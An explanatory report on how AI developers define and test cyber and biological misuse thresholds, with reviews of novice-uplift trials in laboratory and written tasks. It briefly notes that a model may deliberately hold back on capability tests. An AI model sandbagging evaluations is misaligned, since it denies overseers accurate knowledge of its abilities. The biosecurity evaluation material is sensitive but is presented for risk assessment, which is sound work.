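# What is missing from the evidence on whether AI models cross cyber and biological misuse thresholds

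## What is a capability threshold, and what would show that a model has crossed it?

Advanced AI models can find flaws in software and answer hard questions about laboratory biology. Defenders and scientists use these abilities every day, but the same abilities could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, have each published a safety policy that sets out in advance the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protections. Such a level is usually called a *capability threshold*. When a company judges that a new model has reached one, it adds protections such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and tighter security around the model's parameters, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

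A capability threshold is a company's promise to act if a model becomes dangerous. The company has to recognize when this has happened, though it does not have to predict when it will. Recognizing it is difficult, and the published evidence behind these judgments has large gaps.

Policies of this kind are now widespread. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) trace them to the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which ask companies to set out the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate protections. They add that the law increasingly requires such frameworks, through the EU AI Act and California's SB-53. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed twelve published policies and found capability thresholds in nine.

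### What crossing a threshold sets in motion

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

Judging that a model may have crossed a threshold can disrupt its developer's work, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began to monitor every use in which the model acted through software tools on its own. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model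 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use. OpenAI bears these burdens and also runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened the link between threshold and response by separating what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. For its first biological threshold, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections. It recommends that any developer at that threshold make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using the model or stealing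 it. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too but does not guarantee it.

### How the three companies word their thresholds

The Anthropic wording in the table below comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still applied to its models in September 2026. Google DeepMind's comes from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated September 2025. The cyber levels for OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow the text that Anterola and colleagues reproduce. OpenAI's biological levels mainly follow the summary in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards. Google DeepMind also tracks biological risk, but the table includes only its cyber level, which is enough to show how a threshold based on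 harm differs from the others.

In the table, a *zero-day exploit* is a working attack on a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about. A *hardened* system is one whose owners have set it up to resist attack.

| Company and level | What the model must be able to do, or cause | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | | |
| Anthropic | No threshold | None |
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles that limit the scale of cyber operations, either by automatically carrying out entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding flaws that matter in real operations and turning them into working attacks | None |
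| OpenAI, Critical | Working without human help, find and build zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems"; or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal | None |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
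| **Biological and chemical** | | |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Substitute for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
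| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | The tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention | None |

Anthropic's policy currently has no capability threshold for cyber. Version 2.2 listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyberattacks, but left the exact threshold undecided. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 dropped the category without setting one. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then and has not restored the category. The company can still test its models for hacking ability, but the policy doesn't commit it to any action, whatever the results.

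OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewriting was already under way. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with separate risk tiers for cyber offense and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

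### Ability or harm

OpenAI's two cyber levels name an ability, so a tester has to find out whether the model can do the thing described. Google DeepMind's cyber level names a harm, and a test of the model can supply only part of the answer. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as a product:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

*N* is the number of attacks that people attempt in a year, *P* is the chance that an attack succeeds, and *h* is the damage when it does. A threshold based on harm concerns how much a model adds to their product. This depends on the model's ability and on how many attackers there are, since doubling the success rate of an attack nobody attempts adds no harm. It also depends on how good the defenses are and whether the company offers the model to everyone or to a few vetted customers.

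The same model can therefore meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's, as Anterola and colleagues observe. They want every company to restate its threshold as expected harm, so that outsiders could compare and audit the results. There is a good case for this, since harm is what people care about. But the conversion needs estimates of attackers and defenses that nobody has measured well, and Anterola and colleagues call their own parameter values illustrative. Two careful people with identical test results could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed a harm threshold, and they would have less to disagree about if the threshold were defined by an ability.

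The definitions still leave some room for interpretation. "Many hardened real-world critical systems" does not specify how many systems, and "significantly help" and "meaningful" assistance are not quantified either. Companies interpret these phrases using cut-off scores on particular tests. For several of its biology tests, OpenAI uses the score of an expert at the 80th percentile as what it calls an indicative threshold. It consulted 14 outside experts for its newer tests of the biological Critical level, and says those cut-offs are difficult to set. Anthropic does not fix its tests in advance because, it says, the field is moving too fast. In both cases, someone at the company has to decide whether a score meets the policy's definition.

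### Help compared with what?

Several of the thresholds depend on how much a model helps a person. This is usually called *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with some stated alternative, the *baseline*. The baseline might be the internet alone, the internet plus older AI models, or no AI, and the choice can greatly change the measured uplift.

Suppose that 10 percent of novices can complete some task with the tools of 2021, 20 percent with the best model of 2023, and 30 percent with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 10 over the 2023 model. It might be close to zero over a competitor's model released the month before, even though novices are three times as likely to succeed as they were before such models existed.

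The main argument for a fixed baseline is that if each model is compared only with the last, many small improvements can add up to a large one without any model crossing a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this problem in its biological High level by comparing models with the tools of 2021. The Astra system card paraphrases the definition and leaves the comparison out. Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline, but only for novel weapons. It names no baseline for non-novel weapons, so "significantly help" could mean more help than a textbook gives or more help than last year's chatbot gives.

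Fixed baselines get harder to recreate every year. A researcher who wants to compare a new model with the tools of 2021 has to find people who can work as if it were 2021, even though AI systems now write part of what a search engine returns. Most researchers will settle for a more convenient comparison, so their trials won't measure what the threshold describes.

Thresholds defined only by what a model can do avoid this difficulty. If a model can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target by itself, it does not matter how well a person would have done without it.

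### Four kinds of evidence

Companies and outside testers draw on four kinds of evidence, and each can show something different.

- A **benchmark** is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It shows whether a model can do those particular tasks, cheaply enough that testers can repeat it for every new model.
- A **trial with people** has some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. It shows uplift directly, for those participants and that task.
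- A **cyber range** is a simulated computer network. It shows whether a model can join many separate steps into a complete attack.
- **Expert judgment** comes from specialists who probe a model themselves or weigh the other evidence. It can show things that no prepared test covers, such as whether a flaw that a model has found is really new, though a second expert may disagree with the first.

The most relevant kind of evidence depends on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's first biological threshold is about people with basic technical backgrounds, so a trial that recruits such people comes closest to testing it, and a benchmark of expert questions is at best an indirect sign. OpenAI's cyber levels are about what the model can do, so a cyber range or a demonstration in front of experts is more relevant. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a combination of benchmarks and expert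 assessments for Astra's cyber rating. For Astra's biological rating, OpenAI relied on four benchmarks, outside testing, attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous answers, and earlier laboratory trials with people. Model tests alone cannot establish whether a model has crossed a threshold based on expected harm, which also requires an estimate of who would attack, how often, and with what success.

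### Why ruling out is harder than showing

*Ruling out* a threshold means showing, with evidence strong enough to act on, that a model is below it. This is harder than showing that a model has crossed it.

If a model breaks into a hardened system once under fair conditions, it has shown that it can break into that system. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused the request or deliberately held back, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. OpenAI therefore calls its test results a lower bound on what Astra can do.

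Chance makes the imbalance worse. If a model fails a task twelve times out of twelve, its true success rate could still be as high as roughly 22 percent by the usual 95 percent standard, because a model with that rate would fail all twelve attempts about 5 percent of the time. A 22 percent success rate would be very useful to an attacker who can keep trying. By the same arithmetic, twelve successes out of twelve put the true rate at 78 percent or more, which is more than enough to conclude that the ability exists. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested it on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

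OpenAI's Critical cyber level has two conditions joined by "or", so evidence that a model meets either one is enough to show that it has crossed the threshold. Ruling that out requires evidence against both conditions.

Successes also need careful interpretation. A model may score well because its training data contained the answers, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI worried about this with one hacking benchmark on which Astra scored 100 percent, so it built a second version from more recently disclosed flaws. A single break-in also doesn't establish that a model can break into "many" systems. A success proves that the model can do what it did in the test, but concluding that it has crossed the threshold takes further argument.

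Failing a test can be informative if the test is easier than the real task and the real task requires the same skill. OpenAI makes an argument of this form about the biological Critical level. In one of its tests, the model predicts how small changes to a protein will affect what the protein does. OpenAI considers this more constrained than designing something new, and reasons that a low score may indicate limited ability at the harder task. The argument is sound only if nobody could reach the harder goal another way, for example by having the model run specialized software or by making up for poor predictions with more laboratory work. Testing the model's predictions alone cannot show whether those routes would work.

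Because it is so hard to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, companies sometimes act before they know whether it has. On August 7, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not exclude the Critical level. Under this kind of rule, a weak test leads to extra caution rather than false comfort, as long as the company admits the test is weak.

### Where the newest models stood in December 2026

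On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. The company had released its first model rated High in cyber only that February, and Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also rated High. OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and the system card lists it as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

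OpenAI states that Astra meets the threshold in cybersecurity. In biology, it is "treating" Astra as High as a precaution, which is closer to declining to rule out the ability than to claiming that the model has it. OpenAI made this decision after Astra scored above the cut-offs on three of four benchmarks, and it adds that further laboratory trials with people might change its mind. It also concluded that Astra does not need to be treated as Critical in biology, because the model fell short of the cut-off on all four current tests for that level. This last conclusion is an attempt to rule out a threshold, so it depends more on the quality of the tests than the other two do.

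OpenAI released the successor models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026, together with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI rates both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

These ratings describe what the models can do, but safeguards limit what the public can do with them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, notes that testers disabled the cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, and that the results do not reflect performance with them in place. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and to widen access later for defensive work.

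Anthropic's policy contains no cyber threshold, so its models have no cyber rating to compare with OpenAI's. The policy does have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic commits to discussing whether it believes its models have crossed them in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. A new model does not automatically lead to a new Risk Report, but Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already covered. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by harm, whereas OpenAI defines its thresholds by ability, so a model could in principle be as good at hacking as one that OpenAI rates High and still fall below Google DeepMind's threshold.

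## Does AI help untrained people do laboratory biology?

Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons and OpenAI's High level in biology both concern people with little specialist training. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps such people do laboratory work. Some participants had access to large language models (LLMs). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that this access made no significant difference to how many participants completed the main tasks.

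The trial is weak evidence that a lack of hands-on skill keeps novices from doing harm, however much information a chatbot provides, though some readers drew that conclusion. Very few people in either group finished, and researchers who later reviewed the participants' notebooks found that many in the AI group had been working from a plan that could not succeed.

### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. Only 22 reported a bachelor's or master's degree in any subject, so as a group they had slightly less training than the science graduates in Anthropic's example.

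Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The warm-up was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. Three "core" tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring how much of a genetic molecule a sample contained. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They worked alone, chose their own materials from a list that included useless ones, and could repeat tasks as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

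The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. GPT-5 became available to them about two weeks before the study ended. For the internet group, Active Site blocked every AI tool that it knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. This baseline is fairly close to the "tools of 2021" in OpenAI's framework, though the web had changed since then. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

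Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to link the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to manage all of that. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, and could study in the evenings and ask other people for help, both of which the trial's rules forbade.

### What the trial found

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the AI group about three times in four (P = 0.759).

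The table below combines the analysis by Hong and colleagues with the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The *confidence interval* is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the result.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) | 0.759 |
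| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) | 0.192 |
| Measuring a genetic molecule | 10% | 7% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) | 0.290 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and AI users also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded at cell culture against 63 percent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). This result calls for some caution because dropping the people who stopped coming means that chance alone no longer determines who is in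 each group, and testing several tasks will sometimes produce a low P value by luck.

The AI group's lead in virus production partly reflects its lead in cell culture, because participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt to produce the virus. Among those who passed, 14 of 53 AI users (26 percent) produced the virus, compared with 9 of 42 participants in the internet group (21 percent).

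Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, using a statistical model, they estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability that AI helped people get further, depending on the task.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62) and the chance of completing all three core tasks by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after the trial had ended, which gave them more freedom than fixing a plan in advance would have. Other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates, but their results for individual tasks differed. A modest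 benefit is most likely, though it is still possible that there was none.

### What a trial of this size can exclude

The trial's main result depends on the nine people who finished, four of the 77 AI users and five in the internet group. If two more AI users had finished, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8 percent to 6.6 percent. With five finishers in the internet group, at least 13 AI users would have had to finish for AI's advantage to be statistically significant under the trial's own test.

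A standard approximation gives the number of people, *n*, that each group needs:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's *power*) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. Suppose 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, as in the trial.

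| True success rate with AI | Size of the effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 21.6% | 15 percentage points more | About 80 |
| 13.2% | Twice the baseline | About 320 |
| 9.4% | 1.42 times the baseline, as in the pooled estimate | About 1,500 |

The number of participants needed rises steeply because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number. Active Site tested only whether AI helped, not whether it harmed, and such a one-sided test needs about a fifth fewer participants. Even with that reduction, the trial was large enough to detect a 15-point rise but far too small to detect a doubling reliably.

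From pilot work, Active Site expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. About 75 people per group would have been more than enough to detect a gap that wide. At the actual success rates, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. At rates this low, doubling the odds nearly doubles the success rate.

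The confidence interval for the core tasks ends at a rise of 6.9 percentage points. A 15-point rise is well outside it, but a doubling of the baseline, which would be a rise of 6.6 points, is just inside. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices, or even one in five, to do this work within eight weeks. It does not show whether those models doubled the number who could, and a doubling could reasonably count as significant help under Anthropic's policy.

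The average result also may not apply to the most capable participants, who are arguably more relevant to a misuse threshold than the average recruit. Five people in the internet group completed everything. Only one or two would have if success at cloning were unrelated to success at producing the virus, so success was concentrated in a few capable people. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were also more likely to succeed at cell culture. The trial had too few of these people to measure how much AI helps them.

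### What experts had forecast

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before they knew the outcome: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

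Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 percent and 40 percent. Superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 percent. The subgroups are small and the differences between them are noisy, but the virologists greatly overestimated how well novices would do even without AI, perhaps because they no longer notice how much they know.

After respondents learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. Thirty of the 65 who answered again did not change their estimate. Because the trial leaves so much uncertain, a small revision seems about right.

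### How participants used the models

A trial with people measures the combined effect of what a model can do and how well people use it. AI users in the trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but the total text that models generated for each user ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments). A senior author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that 40 percent of AI users never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. The 40 percent figure is uncertain because the researchers could not count images that participants sent to Claude.

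Participants who used AI more did not do clearly better. Cell culture was the only task with enough successes to make this comparison, and neither the amount of text nor the number of images predicted success there. However, the interval around the estimate for text is wide enough to include a large benefit. Nobody assigned participants to use AI more or less, so those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

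Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users lowered their opinion of how much the models helped, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which would make sense if watching someone do a task teaches more than reading about it.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which follow-up questions to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Four hours of general training before the trial evidently did not fix this. More practiced users might have gained more from the same models, so the trial may understate how much the models could help someone determined to learn to use them.

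### Where the AI group went wrong

Molecular cloning was the only task on which the AI group did worse, which is surprising because part of the task is done on a computer. Participants had to work out which materials would fit together before starting the lab work. The original analysis credited 56 AI users with requesting the correct materials, but only 12 completed the task. By that count, the other 44 appeared to have known what to do but been unable to carry out the lab work.

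In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many of the 56 had requested both correct and incorrect materials, then used the incorrect ones. Only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt.

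| Stage of the cloning task | AI users |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Credited with the correct materials in the original analysis | 56 |
| Used a workable combination and method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 did (41 percent), compared with 12 of 56 (21 percent) in the original count. If all 60 who requested materials had started from a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 of the 77 AI users (32 percent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 may have been more careful people to begin with, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those with the wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway.

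The recount changes what the trial shows about hands-on skill, because a large share of the failures happened before skill at the bench could matter. The models' mistakes contributed to those failures, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often got this task wrong. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed, so bad advice does not explain all the failures. These counts cover only the AI group, so they cannot show whether people searching the internet went wrong at the same point.

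### The dispute over hands-on skill

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that is hard to write down, such as recognizing by eye that cells are unhealthy. If novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, better chatbots will not help them much, but if they fail because of bad advice, every improvement in the models brings them closer to succeeding.

The low completion rates and the popularity of YouTube make it easy to argue that tacit knowledge matters. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that an untrained person's main barrier in biology is often skill rather than knowledge, and that describing a design is very different from carrying it out.

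A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, tested ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They tried to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to make a harmless protein. Five people used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five AI users finished, compared with one of the five others. After a second attempt, four AI users and three of the others had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three AI users and two of the others.

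With groups this small, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in AI's favor about a quarter of the time. Experts also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, so the study does not show what people could have done without expert help. It is more useful for showing how the AI's help went wrong. In an early version, a model that could see and speak kept telling participants to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text model did better, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should aim for detailed observation instead of statistical significance. Observation can show how AI helps, but a company deciding whether that help is "significant" also needs some idea of how much it helps.

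SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) take the opposite view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They contend that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which many thousands of students learn every year.

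Active Site's results partly support Jia and colleagues. Of the novices who had only the internet, 78 percent learned to measure liquids accurately and 55 percent kept cells alive, far more than the researchers had expected for a task that people usually learn from a mentor. But most of the students they cite had teachers, and Active Site's novices, who had none, rarely managed all three core tasks. Hardly anyone on either side denies that pipetting is learnable or that troubleshooting is hard. They disagree about how much troubleshooting a dangerous project would require. Active Site's trial cannot answer that, because its tasks were harmless and simplified, and participants never had to combine them.

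### Would newer models help more?

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

That is plausible, but the finding covers only the advice, not whether novices would follow better advice or how many would then fail at the bench, as 17 of the 29 did. Models also still make errors. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October test of whether models can plan complete cloning experiments, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27 percent of the tasks that required a full protocol. Even with ten attempts at each task, it left 14 of 50 unsolved. The test is harder than the trial, where participants chose from a short list of supplied pieces, so models may well have mastered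 the easier problem without being reliable at the harder one.

Better models have already made a large difference on written biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on such tasks, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with AI were about four times as accurate. For laboratory work, the same review, published in September, still relies on Active Site's 2025 trial and describes the evidence as mixed.

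No laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December, although companies may have unreleased results. Active Site intends to repeat its trial, but such trials are slow relative to model releases, and four new frontier models came out while the first one was running. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents what a 2026 repeat would find, and the median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 5.2 percent in 2025. Another trial with 153 people would have almost no chance of detecting a difference that small.

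## What do trials with written plans and test questions add?

Laboratory trials take months, so researchers more often ask participants to answer questions or write a plan, then score the results using an answer key or a panel of specialists. These written trials take days and can cover tasks that would be too dangerous to let participants carry out. However, they don't show whether a plan would have worked.

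The early trials found no statistically significant difference between people with AI and people without it. In 2024, RAND had 15 small teams plan a fictional biological attack. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use AI. The teams with AI scored 0.94 times as high as the others, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2024, OpenAI gave 50 experts and 50 students research tasks related to biological threats. Those with GPT-4 scored 1.15 times as high as those without it. Both trials tested models from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

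### Novices and hard biology questions

More recent models have produced much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities or social sciences, worked through six sets of questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

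AI had a very large effect on novices' accuracy, raising it from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times as high. The headline result is that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

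Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that have expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, the novices scored 28 percent and the experts 22 percent. But the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30, so the results might have been different with equal time.

Models working alone often did even better than the novices who used them. On questions about molecular biology techniques, the models scored 49 percent and the novices 25 percent. The main exception was a set of very difficult short-answer questions, on which the novices scored 28 percent and the best model 21 percent. This exception may not mean much, because some of those questions were online in full and a few participants found them.

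The effect is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it depends heavily on a few people, because the same ten participants answered all six sets of questions. The study therefore tested many questions on only a few kinds of novice.

AI made no clear difference on one task set, a six-part virology design exercise. It was the longest task and the closest to planning a whole project. The internet group scored 58 percent and the AI group 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the most important scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's help on the other tasks may have been finding information. This result is weaker than the others because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

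### Why AI can help on paper but not at the bench

Active Site's laboratory trial used models of the same generation and found no significant difference in how many novices finished. The two results are compatible, partly because a model can directly supply the answers to a written test. About 80 percent of AI users in the written study asked the models for answers to key questions, and a person who copies a correct answer gets full marks without understanding it. People working in a laboratory also have to notice that there is something to ask, because no test gives them the questions.

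A laboratory trial can also be too small to detect a benefit that AI provides at the planning stage. Suppose a novice must have a workable plan and carry it out to succeed, and AI raises the share of novices with such a plan from 20 percent to 60 percent. If only one in ten of those people can do the laboratory work, with or without AI, the overall success rate triples from 2 percent to 6 percent. A trial would need about 370 people in each group to detect that change reliably, and Active Site's trial had about 76.

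The written tests measured many more outcomes than the laboratory trial, which recorded success or failure on a handful of tasks. The six question sets contained about 200 questions, many of which novices rarely got right without AI. AI users stayed behind the experts only on the set about molecular biology techniques, which is consistent with the laboratory trial, where Active Site's AI group fell behind on molecular cloning.

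A large improvement in people's answers to written questions shows that AI removes one obstacle. How much this matters depends on how many people would still fail at a later step.

### Writing a plan and improving one

Amazon has run the largest trial of written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 527 participants planned fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. None had completed a degree in the field, but all except those in the nuclear part had taken at least one relevant college course. The model was unreleased, and participants knew it only by a false name.

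Amazon divided the participants in each domain into three groups of roughly 45:

- The **internet group** wrote a plan in one day using a search engine.
- The **AI group** did the same with the model's help.
- The **revision group** wrote a plan without AI on the first day, then spent four hours on a second day revising it with the model.

This design separates two kinds of help. Comparing the AI group's plans with all the plans people wrote without AI shows how much the model helps someone write a plan from scratch. Comparing the revision group's first and second versions shows how much it helps improve an existing plan. But nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from the extra time.

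At least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorist or criminal tactics graded each plan. The graders did not know whether the plan's author had used AI, and staff removed any accidental mention of the model. Amazon counted the model's help as "material" only if the same measure improved in both comparisons. The improvement had to be at least 10 percent of the scale and statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures.

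Only the radiological plans met this standard. AI most clearly improved the technical quality of plans that people wrote with it from the start. In chemistry, AI improved the operational side of existing plans but not their technical quality. Biology showed the least uplift of the four.

In at least one domain, AI significantly improved performance on one kind of task and significantly hurt performance on the other. Technical specialists gave the AI group's radiological plans an average 28 percent chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17 percent for plans people wrote alone and then revised with AI. The model may be more useful before someone has committed to an approach, but the trial did not test that explanation.

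The trial also shows that expert-level answers don't always produce uplift. Specialists rated the instruction in 69 percent of the AI-assisted chemical plans as equal to an expert's or better, yet the trial found no material uplift in chemistry. A model can give excellent instruction and still add little if people can find comparable information elsewhere.

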